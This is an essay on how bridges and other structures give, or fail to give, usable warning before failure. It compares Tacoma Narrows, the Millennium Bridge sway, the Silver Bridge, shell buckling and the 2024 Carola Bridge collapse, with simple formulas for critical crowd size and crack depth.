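If the threshold was about 20 miles per hour, the bridge should have twisted long before November. It had stood still in winds of 35 miles per hour and survived storms of more than 50. Estimates of the threshold vary, but the MIT course note's figure of about 40 is also below the speed of those storms. Something must have prevented the twisting earlier, or something new must have started it on 7 November.

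The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) thought it "reasonably certain" that the first failure was the slipping of a steel band clamped around the north main cable at mid-span, where the diagonal ties were attached. They thought this slipping probably started the twisting. They found no evidence that months of vertical motion had damaged the structure, although the motion had sometimes put the mid-span ties under very high stress. STRUCTURE magazine reprints their fifteen conclusions.

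The ties mattered because the twist tilted the two halves of the span in opposite directions, which makes each main cable slide a little lengthwise relative to the deck at mid-span. A tight band and taut ties resist that sliding. Once the band slipped, the north cable could move and was in effect split into two unequal lengths. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* explains that this imbalance passed into the thin girders, which twisted easily. In Irwin and colleagues' slightly different version, one or more of the ties may have broken loose.

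This explanation fits the Tongji engineers' finding that violent twisting could need an initial push. A slipping band could have both removed the restraint and supplied that push. But the ties can only partly explain why the deck had not twisted earlier, because workmen did not fit them until October. If the deck was exposed to strong winds that summer, something else kept it from twisting then.

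### The case for a structural cause

Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola, two mathematicians in Milan, reject the idea that the wind caused a deck that had only bounced to suddenly twist. In *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015), they argue that no wind-based theory has explained this change. They quote Robert Scanlan, a leading advocate of the flutter explanation, who had to appeal to "some fortuitous condition" to account for it.

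Arioli and Gazzola's model has no wind and no damping. It represents the deck as a beam whose cross-sections can rotate, suspended from two cables. The cables' pull is not proportional to their displacement, and this links the vertical and twisting motions. They start the deck bouncing, add a tiny twist and calculate whether it grows. When the bounce has little energy, the twist stays tiny. Above a critical energy, the twist draws energy from the bounce and becomes large. In *A new mathematical explanation of what triggered the catastrophic torsional mode*, they show this happening in a simpler model with 16 linked cross-sections. The twist stays invisible for some time and then grows abruptly, while the bounce shrinks. They accept that wind puts the energy into the bridge and may add to the instability afterwards.

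If they are right, the bounce was a much better warning than it seems, because it was the first stage of the collapse and damping it would have protected the bridge.

The evidence is mostly against this. In their calculations, the deck becomes unstable when its waves have an amplitude of about 4 metres, which they take to be what witnesses saw that day. But the waves that Farquharson measured just before the change had a total travel of about 3 feet, or less than 1 metre. The 2022 simulation used a later version of their equations for the structure and added the wind. In that simulation, the twist began to take over when the bounce had about 1 per cent of the energy that the windless model requires for the same mode. The twist also grew when the deck could not bounce.

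The wind is therefore the better-supported source of the twist's energy. The trigger at 10:03 is less certain, and engineers still disagree about it. The slipping band is the most likely candidate because it explains both the timing and the sudden change of mode.

### Two similar bridges that survived

Two other bridges of the same period, the Bronx-Whitestone and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, had shallow, solid girders and also bounced in the wind. Steinman's firm designed the Deer Isle Bridge. The dimensions below come mainly from Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn't Collapse*.

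| | Tacoma Narrows | Deer Isle | Bronx-Whitestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 1940 | June 1939 | April 1939 |
| Main span (feet) | 2,800 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Width of roadway (feet) | 39 | 23.5 | 74 |
| Span divided by width | 72 | 46 | 31 |
| Span divided by girder depth | 350 | 166 | 209 |

Engineers later settled on 150 as the highest safe ratio of span to depth. All three bridges exceeded it, Tacoma Narrows by far the most. It was also the narrowest for its length, which made it easy to twist.

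Deer Isle began to move during construction. Steinman fitted diagonal stays (wire ropes from the deck to the main cables) and rigid steel ties between the cables and the girders. His partner, Holton Robinson, put the cost at slightly less than $5,000 and wrote in January 1939 that such movement did not indicate any lack of strength or safety. On 2 December 1942 a storm with winds of up to 80 miles per hour drove the deck into 12-foot waves, snapped a quarter of the stays and made the main cables slip through their ties, much as the north cable had slipped at Tacoma. The bridge survived, so a slipping cable is evidently not enough to destroy a bridge that is further from its twisting threshold than Tacoma was.

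Steinman responded with many more stays. *Deer Isle Bridge*, a computer analysis published in 1989, confirmed that his cable bracing was effective against wind-induced motion. Even so, another gale shook the bridge violently in 1972, after which workmen added six stronger ties, and in 1978 the deck moved dangerously in what news reports called a light breeze. Harold Bosch, a federal engineer, tested a model section of the deck in a wind tunnel and found that it twisted much as a Tacoma section did. The motion subsided only in 1993, when he had wedge-shaped edges fitted to the bridge's girders to change the flow of air.

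The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge moved less than Tacoma Narrows, but it kept moving for most of its life. *History and Aesthetics of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge* (2006) lists four rounds of alterations, in 1940, in 1946, in 1988 and starting in 2003. In 1946 engineers built a truss on top of the girders, which made the deck stiffer and heavier. In the 1980s engineers added a tuned mass damper, a heavy weight adjusted to move against the deck's vibration.

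These bridges are good examples of iterative correction. For more than 50 years, their engineers tried a remedy, watched the result and tried again. They had that time because of the bridges' proportions. The visible warning was much the same at Tacoma, but the margin against twisting was smaller and the engineers ran out of time within months. In 1940 the two older bridges may have made the bounce at Tacoma look less serious, because they were moving in the same way and nothing worse had happened to them.

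### Which tests the bridge failed

The engineers had three signs to go on: the bouncing of the real deck, the twisting of Farquharson's model, and the twisting of the real deck on the last morning.

| Test | Bounce of the deck | Twist of the model | Twist of the deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appeared before irreversible harm | Yes, by six months | Yes, by at least five days | Yes, by an hour |
| 2. Belonged to the destructive mechanism | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
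| 3. Left enough time | No | No | For the people, not for the bridge |
| 4. Someone with authority acted | Yes, but the bridge stayed open | Planned deflectors, but the bridge stayed open | Yes, by closing the bridge |
| 5. The repair removed the cause | No | Doubtful | No repair was possible |

The second test matters most for the bounce. The bounce led the engineers to spend their first five months on jacks and cables meant to stop the deck from moving up and down. It was useful in one way, because it prompted the state to pay for a wind-tunnel study, which produced a sign of the right mechanism.

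The bridge failed the third test by a fairly small margin. The first deflectors would have been in place ten days after the collapse, so they might have been installed in time if the study had finished earlier. Irwin and colleagues mention that before the collapse the state also consulted Theodore von Karman, a leading aerodynamicist who later sat on the federal board, but he did not have time to develop a solution.

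The authorities responded to the danger by trying remedies from May onwards, and they had begun work on a contract for the deflectors five days after Farquharson finished. They could have closed the bridge in high winds, which would have made the last morning safer for the people on it, but the empty deck would still have fallen. They turned down the stays and ties that Steinman had proposed during the summer. He later wrote that the engineer in charge rushed to order wire rope for stays on the morning of the collapse. ASCE reports this as Steinman's own account, and he had a professional interest in showing that he could have saved the bridge.

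His remedy might not have worked anyway. Ammann and colleagues doubted that any stays could have made up for the deck's extreme flexibility. The steel ropes at Tacoma pulled taut and went slack with every wave until they broke. Rigid ties like those at Deer Isle might have done better, but engineers still disagree about that.

The deflectors are the more troubling case, because the engineers had already agreed on them. Ammann and colleagues could not tell from the evidence whether streamlining would have reduced the bounce, and they had some evidence that it would have made the deck less stable against twisting. Bosch's success at Deer Isle shows that shaped edges can work, but he chose an asymmetric form because a symmetrical one can cause its own vibrations. Farquharson's deflectors might have saved the bridge, or they might have reduced the bounce and reassured everyone while lowering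 the wind speed at which the deck would twist.

For the replacement bridge, the designers required the deck to stay stable in winds of 118 miles per hour, even when the air struck it at an angle of up to 15 degrees. Farquharson's team tested 76 cross-sections before they found one that met this requirement.

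## The Millennium Bridge: why the sway could be stopped and repaired

The crowd supplied the force that made the Millennium Bridge sway. People pushed less once they could hardly walk, and they could leave the bridge within minutes. The engineers then had an intact structure to study and as much time as they needed. At Tacoma Narrows the force came from the wind, which nobody could reduce, and no repair could have been ready in time.

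### Three days in June

The bridge has a north span of 81 metres, a centre span of 144 and a south span of 108. On 10 June 2000 the sideways movement began as soon as people started to cross, according to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*. The south span swayed at about 0.8 cycles per second and the centre span in two modes, at about 0.5 and 1.0. The north span swayed on fewer occasions, at about 1.0. *Crowd-induced lateral bridge vibration* (Carroll, 2013) gives these frequencies, along with estimates from video footage of a largest displacement of around 70 millimetres and an acceleration of up to a quarter of gravity. Arup's *Millennium Bridge, London* gives a larger movement of 100 millimetres each way. The deck's up-and-down movement stayed within normal limits.

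At the busiest times the deck held 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre. On 11 June the authorities let fewer people on at once, but the sway still came back from time to time, according to a 2002 article in *Modern Steel Construction* by Douglas Taylor, whose company made the dampers for the repair. A limit on numbers works only if it is below the critical number of walkers, which nobody yet knew. The bridge closed on 12 June.

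### Why the sway limited itself

A crowd can drive a bridge sideways only while people are able to walk. On the opening day the sway grew until many people stopped or held on to the balustrades, which reduced the force they put on the bridge. The wind at Tacoma had no such limit and kept driving the deck even at a tilt of 45 degrees.

The sway is also limited by how hard people can push sideways. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (Abdulrehem and Ott, 2008) models the north span with walkers who each push with at most 25 newtons, roughly the weight of two and a half litres of water. With 200 people walking in time with the span's natural frequency, the model gives a steady sway of about 6 centimetres. With 700, about as many as the span can hold, it gives 23 centimetres and a sideways acceleration as strong as gravity. Nobody could walk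 on a deck moving like that, so in a full crowd, loss of footing must limit the sway before it gets that large.

Belykh and colleagues simulated the bridge with three models of a walker and also found that the sway depends on how people walk. In the simplest model, people never change the timing of their steps, and the sway grows without limit. In the other two, the timing responds to the motion of the deck, and the sway levels off. They warn, however, that there is too little evidence for designers to rely on walkers to limit the sway.

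This limit also protects the bridge better than it protects the people on it, because it takes effect when people are losing their balance and, in a dense crowd, may fall or panic. Belykh and colleagues list a footbridge at Geneva airport that swayed in 2002 as people evacuated it quickly, in a scene that "bordered on panic". That bridge did not collapse, and neither did the one in Cambodia where 456 people died in a stampede.

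### Taking the load away

Once people stopped walking, the sway died away. At a damping ratio of 1 per cent, sway in the centre span's slowest sideways mode halves about every 22 seconds, so a sway of 70 millimetres would shrink to less than 5 millimetres in a minute and a half. Standing still stops the sway faster than leaving the bridge, because people on their way to the exit are still walking.

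Closing the bridge then kept the load off it for as long as the engineers needed. Taylor reports that the owner would not accept even a temporary limit on the number of people on the bridge, so it had to be either fully repaired or kept closed.

Arup describes the movement as entirely safe, while Taylor calls it hazardous. Neither is neutral, since Arup designed the bridge and Taylor's company sold the remedy. But both can be right, because the movement endangered people's footing rather than the cables. The engineers stopped the sway by adding devices to the existing structure.

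Not every bridge with a similar fault has recovered so well. Being able to stop the motion is not enough if the structure has other faults. The Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn, a wooden footbridge opened in 2013, was meant to bounce lightly, but the bouncing increased and it began to sway as well. *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2017) reports that its owner closed it and hired Arup to plan a repair. It reopened in 2017 after repairs costing $2.5 million, but doubts about its structure led to its demolition in 2019.

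### Finding the critical number

Because the sway stopped when people stopped walking, the engineers could safely reproduce it on the real bridge, whereas Farquharson could reproduce the twisting at Tacoma only on models. The engineers first ran laboratory tests of people walking on moving surfaces, at Imperial College and Southampton University. In July 2000 they had 100 people walk back and forth along one span of the bridge while accelerometers recorded how it moved. They also used a mechanical shaker to measure the frequencies and damping of the empty deck.

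From these records the engineers worked out how much force the walkers must have supplied. On average it was about 300 newtons for each metre per second of the deck's sideways velocity, at frequencies from 0.5 to 1.0 cycles per second. When the deck moved at 0.1 metres per second, each person therefore pushed with about 30 newtons in the direction it was already going. The engineers wrote this as

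F = kV

where F is the average force from one walker, V the deck's sideways velocity and k the constant of 300.

The critical number of walkers can be found by comparing the energy they put in with the energy damping takes out. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) presents Arup's analysis, and Carroll derives the number from forces. The same result comes more quickly from power, which is force multiplied by velocity.

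Suppose a span sways in a single arc, with velocity V at its middle and none at its ends. At a place where the deck moves at a fraction φ of V, a walker pushes with a force kφV and so supplies a power of kφ²V². If N walkers spread evenly along the arc, φ² averages one half, and together they supply

power in = NkV²/2

Damping resists the motion with a force of 4πζfMV. Here ζ is the damping ratio, f is the frequency and M is the modal mass, meaning the share of the bridge's mass that counts as moving in that mode. Damping therefore removes

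power out = 4πζfMV²

The two are equal when

N = 8πζfM/k

This is the critical number. The velocity has cancelled out, so the number is the same whether the sway is large or too small to feel. Two Arup engineers, Low and Burnton, point out in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* that a bridge does not become unstable at any particular size of movement.

For the north span, Abdulrehem and Ott use a frequency of 1.03 cycles per second, a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms and a damping ratio of 0.75 per cent. These values give

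N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73

The engineers tested this span before they added any damping. Newland, the independent adviser to the trust that paid for most of the bridge, describes the test in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. People walked at a pace that matched the span's sideways mode, and the engineers increased their number in steps. The movement rose only slightly until 166 people were walking. Then it grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test before it levelled off, so their results do not show how large the sway would have become. Abdulrehem and Ott describe the onset as rather abrupt.

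The calculated number is less than half of the observed one. Carroll says that Arup reported a good match between the formula and its own tests, so the error most likely comes from the inputs, especially the damping. Taylor puts the original damping at about 0.5 per cent, while the value that Belykh and colleagues used in their simulations is equivalent to 2 per cent. Damping in this range would give a critical number between 49 and 195, and a damping ratio of 1.7 per cent would give 166.

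Two other effects could have delayed the onset. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number. It seemed to need a trigger, possibly wind. The sway also takes time to grow. If the critical number was 73 and ten more people joined every minute, about 120 would be walking by the time the sway had grown a hundredfold.

The formula is a good guide to what makes a bridge susceptible, but it gives a reliable number only if someone has measured the damping of the finished bridge. Low and Burnton warn that designers are unlikely to know this damping with any confidence and that textbook values should be used cautiously. An engineer who knew the formula in 1999 could have seen that a large crowd might make the bridge sway, but not whether it would take 50 people or 200 to start the north span swaying.

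### Almost no sign below the critical number

Newland estimates that the north span can hold about 700 people, so it became unstable when it was less than a quarter full. Shortly before that, the people walking on it would have noticed very little. Low and Burnton contrast this with vertical movement, which people feel getting steadily worse. Pedestrian comfort is a common measure of a footbridge's performance, but *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* notes that a bridge can become unstable sideways even if nobody has found it uncomfortable before.

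The Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal behaved similarly in tests listed by Belykh and colleagues. Its sideways acceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people on it and 1.2 with 145, so about twice as many people produced six times the acceleration.

The Millennium Bridge reached its critical load on its first day because so many people came to see it. Carroll notes that opening-day crowds are usually far denser than later ones. If fewer people had come that day, the bridge might have carried ordinary traffic for years, and people might have wrongly believed it was steady.

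Some older bridges support the warning from Arup's engineers against relying on a bridge's past performance. *Dynamic Behaviour of Footbridges Subjected to Pedestrian-Induced Vibrations* (Hauksson, 2005) reports that the Alexandra Bridge in Ottawa was about 100 years old when a crowd watching fireworks made it sway strongly in July 2000. The Brooklyn Bridge swayed in 2003, when a power cut sent crowds across it on foot, and people who stood still could not keep their balance.

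The usual design checks would not have revealed the problem either. In normal walking, the sideways force is about a tenth of the vertical force, and engineers assumed that the sideways forces from people walking out of step would largely cancel. Hauksson later analysed the bridge using the loads in British and international standards, and by those standards it performed well.

The clearest earlier sign was the film of the Auckland Harbour Bridge in 1975, when between 2,000 and 4,000 demonstrators crossed and the northern section swayed at about 0.67 cycles per second. That section spans 190 metres and its deck is a steel box girder, so it has little in common with a slender footbridge.

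More recently, the Toda Park Bridge in Japan swayed by about 10 millimetres under a crowd of several thousand soon after its completion in 1989. The Solférino footbridge in Paris opened in December 1999, six months before the Millennium Bridge, and closed soon afterwards, partly because of sideways movement. But as the Arup engineers wrote in Ingenia, none of the existing descriptions included measurements of the force that the walkers exerted. A designer who had seen the Auckland film would have known that a crowd can make a bridge sway, but could not have calculated how large a crowd it would take.

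### The repair

The engineers installed 37 viscous dampers, which absorb energy by forcing fluid through small openings, and more than 50 tuned mass dampers, which are weights of 1 to 3 tonnes adjusted to the frequency of a particular mode. Taylor's company adapted the viscous dampers from a type used on satellites, because the bridge's dampers had to respond to movements as small as 0.025 millimetres to start working before a sway could build up. Dallard and colleagues first tried a few prototypes on the bridge, and these performed as calculated. On 30 January 2002 about 2,000 people walked across three times at different speeds, and the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened on 22 February 2002, just over 20 months after it closed. Roberts (2005), in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, puts the cost of the repair at $7 million.

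The engineers aimed to raise the critical number above any crowd that could walk on the bridge. They designed for two people per square metre. Their tests had shown that above about 1.8 people per square metre, walkers are too tightly packed to move freely and so push less. On the centre span, which is 4 metres wide, the design load is about 1,150 people. If half of the span's 288 tonnes counts as modal mass, the formula gives a required damping ratio of about 19 per cent, close to the just over 20 per cent that Arup calculated.

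The other option was to make the bridge so stiff that its sideways frequencies would be above 1.3 cycles per second, too fast for walkers to drive. This meant almost tripling the frequency of the slowest mode. Stiffness has to rise with the square of the frequency, so the bridge would have needed to be about nine times as stiff, and more than ten times once the engineers allowed for the weight of the extra steel, which would have spoiled the slender design.

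Another advantage of damping was that the engineers did not have to settle whether walkers fall into step with a moving deck or merely adjust their balance, which researchers still dispute. The formula depends on how much force people exert, whatever the reason, and the tests had measured that force.

### The five tests applied to the sway

The sway on 10 June easily passes the first two tests. It appeared before any irreversible harm, and it was the same motion that would have caused such harm.

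The third test gives different results for the bridge and for the people on it. The sway limited itself, so the structure may never have been close to failing, and the engineers had all the lead time they needed. But people could have fallen or panicked within minutes. The bridge stayed open for two more days after people first struggled to stand on it, and it was partly luck that nobody died in a crush.

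On the fourth test, the authorities did well compared with those at Tacoma. They closed the bridge within two days of opening it, although it was the first new Thames bridge in central London for more than a century and limiting numbers would have been less embarrassing. By 28 June, 16 days after the closure, Arup had publicly blamed the sway on the interaction between the walkers and the moving deck, as Bridge Design & Engineering reported. The repair passes the fifth test because the bridge now has enough damping for the densest crowd that can still walk.

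The quiet behaviour of a half-empty bridge fails the first test, since there was almost nothing to see. The film from Auckland passes the first two tests but fails the fourth, because it did not reach the people designing the London bridge. The fault was therefore discovered only when the opening crowd walked across. If the crowd on 10 June had been smaller, the discovery would have come on a later busy day, when there might have been nobody there to close the bridge.

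## Failures that give no usable sign, and how common they are

At Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge, the load rose until it passed a critical value. A structure can also reach its threshold by weakening over many years until an ordinary load breaks it, and it may not move noticeably first. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed this way in 1967 under everyday traffic, and part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden did so in 2024 with no traffic on it. Thin shells, such as tanks and pressure hulls, can also fail with little visible warning, because small flaws in their shape make them much weaker than theory predicts.

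### A crack an eighth of an inch deep

The Silver Bridge carried a highway across the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. It hung from two chains of steel bars instead of wire cables. Each link was a pair of bars with a hole, or eye, at each end, and a pin through the eyes joined one pair to the next. At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, one eye near the Ohio tower broke. Within about a minute, all three spans and both towers had fallen. The collapse killed 46 people, and 31 of the 37 vehicles on the bridge fell (National Transportation Safety Board, *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*).

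The lower side of the eye broke first, almost without stretching. The upper side then took the whole load, bent and tore. The second bar of the pair slipped off the pin, and the chain parted. Structure magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* quotes an interim finding that total collapse was then certain, because the towers stood on rocker seats and could not stay upright without the chains.

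A crack had been deepening in the steel. *Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material* (Bennett) reports that it had reached 0.11 inches in from the inner surface of the eye. The oxide on its faces differed from the fresh rust around it, so the crack had existed for some time before the bar broke. *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge* (Bennett and Mindlin, 1973) concluded that a crack about an eighth of an inch deep was enough to break the remaining 16 square inches of steel. Averaged over the bridge's 40 years, the crack grew by less than a tenth of a millimetre a year.

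A small crack can break a thick bar because stress concentrates at its tip. Engineers measure this concentration by

K = Yσ√(πd)

where σ is the stress in the surrounding steel, d the depth of the crack and Y a number that depends on its shape and position. The steel breaks when K reaches a limit, K₍c₎, called its fracture toughness. The critical depth is therefore

d = (1/π)(K₍c₎/Yσ)²

Doubling the stress or halving the toughness cuts the critical crack depth to a quarter. Bennett and Mindlin blame both high local stress and steel of low toughness. A bar with a crack shallower than the critical depth carries its load almost as well as a sound one, so the deck doesn't sag or sway.

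Inspectors could not see the crack because it was inside the joint, where the eye pressed against the pin. The NTSB judged that no inspection method known even at the time of the investigation could have found it without taking the joint apart, and engineers would have had to take the load off the chain that held up the bridge before doing that. The outside of the bar showed no usable sign either. Steel sheds its paint when it stretches, but Bennett found paint intact to within a sixteenth of an inch of the break along much of the lower fracture. The upper side did stretch and shed paint, but only after the lower side had broken.

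The crack had decades to grow, but the lead time was close to zero because nobody could have recognised a sign before the bar broke. The bridge's designers had no reason to look for such a crack, since engineers in 1927 did not know that corrosion and stress together could crack this kind of steel in ordinary rural air.

The collapse did serve as a warning about other bridges. Bennett noted that a nearly identical bridge was still standing, and he had found no reason to think the broken bar was much more likely to fail than other bars with a similar history.

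### Why thin shells fail early

An empty drinks can may hold the weight of a person standing on it until a tap on its side makes it crumple. Shell buckling is a more sudden version of this. Engineers use thin curved walls because they are very strong for their weight, but much of that strength depends on the curve keeping its shape.

For a perfect sphere under outside pressure, the engineer Robert Zoelly worked out the buckling pressure in 1915:

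p = 2E(h/R)² / √(3(1 − ν²))

Here h is the wall's thickness, R the sphere's radius, E the material's stiffness and ν a measure of how much the material bulges sideways when squeezed. A steel sphere with a one-metre radius and a one-millimetre wall should withstand about 2.4 times atmospheric pressure.

Real spherical shells buckle at lower pressures than theory predicts. The ratio of the measured buckling pressure to the theoretical one is called the knockdown factor, and *Comparing the buckling strength of spherical shells with dimpled versus bumpy defects* (2022) notes that it is always below 1 in experiments on imperfect shells. Even for nearly perfect shells, few experiments or simulations have given a factor above 0.9, according to *A numerical study on the buckling of near-perfect spherical shells* (2024). This may mean that something besides the shape of the shell also lowers the buckling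 pressure.

The main reason for the shortfall is that shells buckle with an abrupt onset. The earlier equation for abrupt onset needs only one more term to show the effect:

da/dt = μa + a³ − a⁵ + ε

Now a is the depth of the buckle, and μ is the load as a fraction of the perfect shell's critical load, minus 1. The constant ε represents a flaw that pushes the wall slightly inwards. With ε at zero, the shell holds until μ = 0. With a small flaw, the nearly undeformed state disappears earlier, at a fraction κ of the theoretical load:

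κ ≈ 1 − 3(ε/2)^(2/3)

A flaw of 0.001 lowers the failure load to 98 per cent of the theoretical value, one of 0.01 to 91 per cent and one of 0.05 to about 75 per cent. The two-thirds power relating flaw size to lost strength is a classic result from the stability theory of the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter. It means that reducing a flaw to one-eighth of its size only reduces the lost strength to a quarter. If the onset were gradual, there would be no jump for a flaw to bring forward, and the wall would just start to bend a little early. Real shells can buckle in many patterns at once, so these numbers illustrate the effect but cannot be used to predict any particular shell's strength.

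The strength of a shell with many flaws depends mostly on the worst one. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024) removed defects from hemispheres in order of severity and found that removing the largest raised the failure load. *Defect-Defect Interactions in the Buckling of Imperfect Spherical Shells* (2023) found that the strengths of shells with randomly sized defects follow a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the weakest link in a chain. If a shell has 100 places where a severe flaw could occur, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of having one, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. A successful test of one shell is therefore weak evidence about the next shell from the same factory.

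As the load rises, the wall resists a sideways push less and less, but its shape changes mostly at the end. With a flaw of 0.01, the equation gives a buckle 0.05 deep at 80 per cent of the theoretical load and 0.17 deep at 91 per cent. The depth then jumps to 0.96. In a real shell this jump usually takes a fraction of a second, too little time for anyone watching to reduce the load.

Instruments can reveal the danger beforehand, though. *Probabilistic buckling of imperfect hemispherical shells containing a distribution of defects* (2022) reports that engineers can predict a shell's strength accurately when they know the shape of a defect in detail. It also mentions poking tests, in which a probe presses on the wall and the resistance indicates how much strength is left. If the shell has many defects, the probe presumably has to press near the one that matters. Both methods require examining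 the shell before loading it, because a bulge appears too late to be a useful warning.

### The Carola Bridge

At about 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024, part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe. The bridge, opened in 1971, had three separate concrete decks side by side, two for road traffic and one for trams. The tram deck was empty when it collapsed, and nobody was hurt. Stadt Dresden's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), the official summary of the expert report, describes a sudden break over a river pier, without any sign beforehand.

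Concrete is strong when squeezed and weak when pulled. In a prestressed bridge, builders therefore run bundles of steel wire through ducts in the concrete, stretch them and fill the ducts with grout. The tension in the wires keeps the concrete squeezed. At the Carola Bridge each bundle had 24 wires, and the amount of unbroken wire fell over the years.

The damage probably began before the bridge opened. Scheerer, Schacht and colleagues explain in *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden* that some of the stretched wires stayed in their ducts without grout while the builders completed the main span. Moisture probably condensed on them. If such moisture is acidic enough, corrosion releases hydrogen, which makes this kind of steel brittle, so it cracks under tension. Grouting stopped the corrosion, but the cracks remained, and decades of trams and temperature changes extended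 them. By the night of the collapse, at the section that broke, more than two-thirds of the wire bundles in the deck slab had at most a fifth of their steel intact.

This kind of damage accelerates. If 100 wires share a load equally and break one after another, the tenth break raises the load on each surviving wire by about 1 per cent, and the ninetieth by 10 per cent. In a real bridge, grout slows this down because it can grip a broken wire, allowing the wire to carry load again further from the break.

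A link built to even out the movements of the three decks also hid the damage. As the tram deck weakened, the neighbouring deck carried more of the load through the link. This probably postponed the collapse for a long time, but it also kept cracks in the concrete small. On the last night the air cooled sharply after two hot weeks, while the river still warmed the bridge from below. Scheerer and colleagues think the resulting stresses, together with the trams that had passed, broke more wires and overloaded the link. The deck collapsed as soon as the link tore.

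Instruments of the time could have detected part of this, although the city's summary makes clear that the usual inspections could not, because they relied on visible changes in the concrete. BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research, had long before described two magnetic methods that had found broken wires in real structures. Engineers magnetise the steel and look for the small north and south poles that form at a break. After the collapse, they opened three suspicious places on the surviving decks and found broken wires in two, including a bundle with nine of its 24 wires broken. They also found broken wires where the method had shown nothing. Even with the asphalt removed, the method can detect breaks only when at least 20 per cent of the wires have broken at the same cross-section.

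Damage at the section that failed was well beyond 20 per cent, so a magnetic survey there might have found it if the probe could have come close enough to the wires. Another possibility is acoustic sensors, which register the sound of each new break but cannot count wires that broke before the sensors were installed. This technique also existed before 2024, but engineers used it only on selected bridges. "No warning" at Dresden therefore means no warning to people carrying out ordinary inspections. At the Silver Bridge, by contrast, no available method would have worked on the assembled joint.

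After the collapse in Dresden, engineers fitted acoustic sensors to the two road decks still standing. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) describe this as a way to monitor the decks' condition until the city had decided what to do with them. Early in 2025 the sensors detected further breaks, which made demolition more urgent. Engineers also considered testing the decks with a trial load but decided against it, because a brittle failure might have come without warning. The test itself could have destroyed the structure, whereas engineers in London could reproduce the sway on the real bridge and stop it by asking people to stand still.

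Inspectors elsewhere in Germany have since found very different conditions in bridges with the same type of at-risk steel. At Großenhain the ducts were fully grouted and looked sound, yet many wires had cracks, and some samples broke without stretching. In one wire the cracks had gone through a third of the cross-section (KHP's *Bauwerksuntersuchungen Grossenhain* (2025)). At Landstuhl the same engineering firm found slight rust and no cracks, and the wires narrowed before they broke, as healthy steel does (KHP's *Bauwerksuntersuchungen Landstuhl* (2025)). The type of steel is therefore a reason to inspect a bridge, but inspectors can't tell from it alone what condition the wires are in.

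Some owners have had time to act. The authorities closed an Elbe bridge at Bad Schandau in November 2024 after a special inspection, tested it under load, and partly reopened it in April 2025 with sensors attached (Stadt Bad Schandau's *Elbebrücke Bad Schandau weiteres Vorgehen*). The Budapester Straße bridge in Dresden, which contains the same steel as the Carola Bridge, closed in June 2026 because of damage. ntv's *Brücke in Dresden droht einzustürzen* (2026) reports that new damage appeared even after it closed and that engineers were hurrying to prop it up. Closing a bridge removes the traffic but leaves its own weight and the tension in its wires. By August 2026 inspectors were checking East German bridges especially strictly, and one of their methods was still to tap the concrete with a hammer and listen (ntv's *Mit Hammer und Gehör*, 2026).

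### What the collapse surveys count

Three cases show that a structure can fail without a usable sign, but not how often this happens. Engineers have compiled several large collections of failures, which seem the obvious place to look for a rate.

The closest thing to an estimate of how common these failures are comes from Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider of ETH Zurich, who analysed 800 cases of structural damage in 1976. They judged that the next person in the chain of work could have caught about a third of the errors that caused the damage by carefully reviewing the documents. Additional checks could have caught another group, somewhat more than half of the total. That leaves about one in eight that nobody could have caught in time.

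This figure measures whether additional checks could have caught the errors, not whether the structures gave any warning in service. A second engineer can find an error in a drawing even if the finished structure never creaks, cracks or sways. Most such errors need correcting before anyone uses the structure, rather than after it shows a fault. The analysts also judged what was detectable after the damage, when they knew which drawing to open, and "additional checks" covers any check that somebody might have thought of doing.

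Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono (2003) collected data on 503 bridge failures that occurred in the United States between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour, in which flowing water carries away the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, caused more than half of them. This helps in deciding which dangers to guard against, but knowing what caused a failure doesn't show whether there was a usable warning. Even when a river is visibly in flood, nobody can see from the road how much of the bed has gone from around a pier, and two failures attributed to scour may differ completely in whether the owner had a measurement to act on. The University of Cambridge's bridge collapse database has the same limitation, since it mainly records where, when and why bridges fell.

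No reliable figure exists for the share of dangerous faults that give a usable warning. To calculate one, somebody would have to record when the first sign appeared, whether people at the time could have recognised it, and how long the repair would have taken. They would also need the same information about bridges that did not fall.

### Missing repairs and signs found afterwards

Collapse records understate how often dangerous faults give a warning, because they leave out the bridges that a warning saved. Suppose 100 bridges have dangerous faults. Seventy show a sign and their owners repair them, 10 show a sign that their owners ignore and then collapse, and 20 collapse without a sign. Four-fifths of the bridges gave a warning, but a collapse database would contain only the 30 that fell, and two-thirds of those gave none.

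Visible motion is probably much more common among well-known cases than among dangerous faults in general. Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge became famous partly because people could watch them move. People have time to film a deck that sways for hours, but usually not a collapse that takes a minute. Repairs to a bridge that never moved noticeably attract little interest outside the organization responsible for it.

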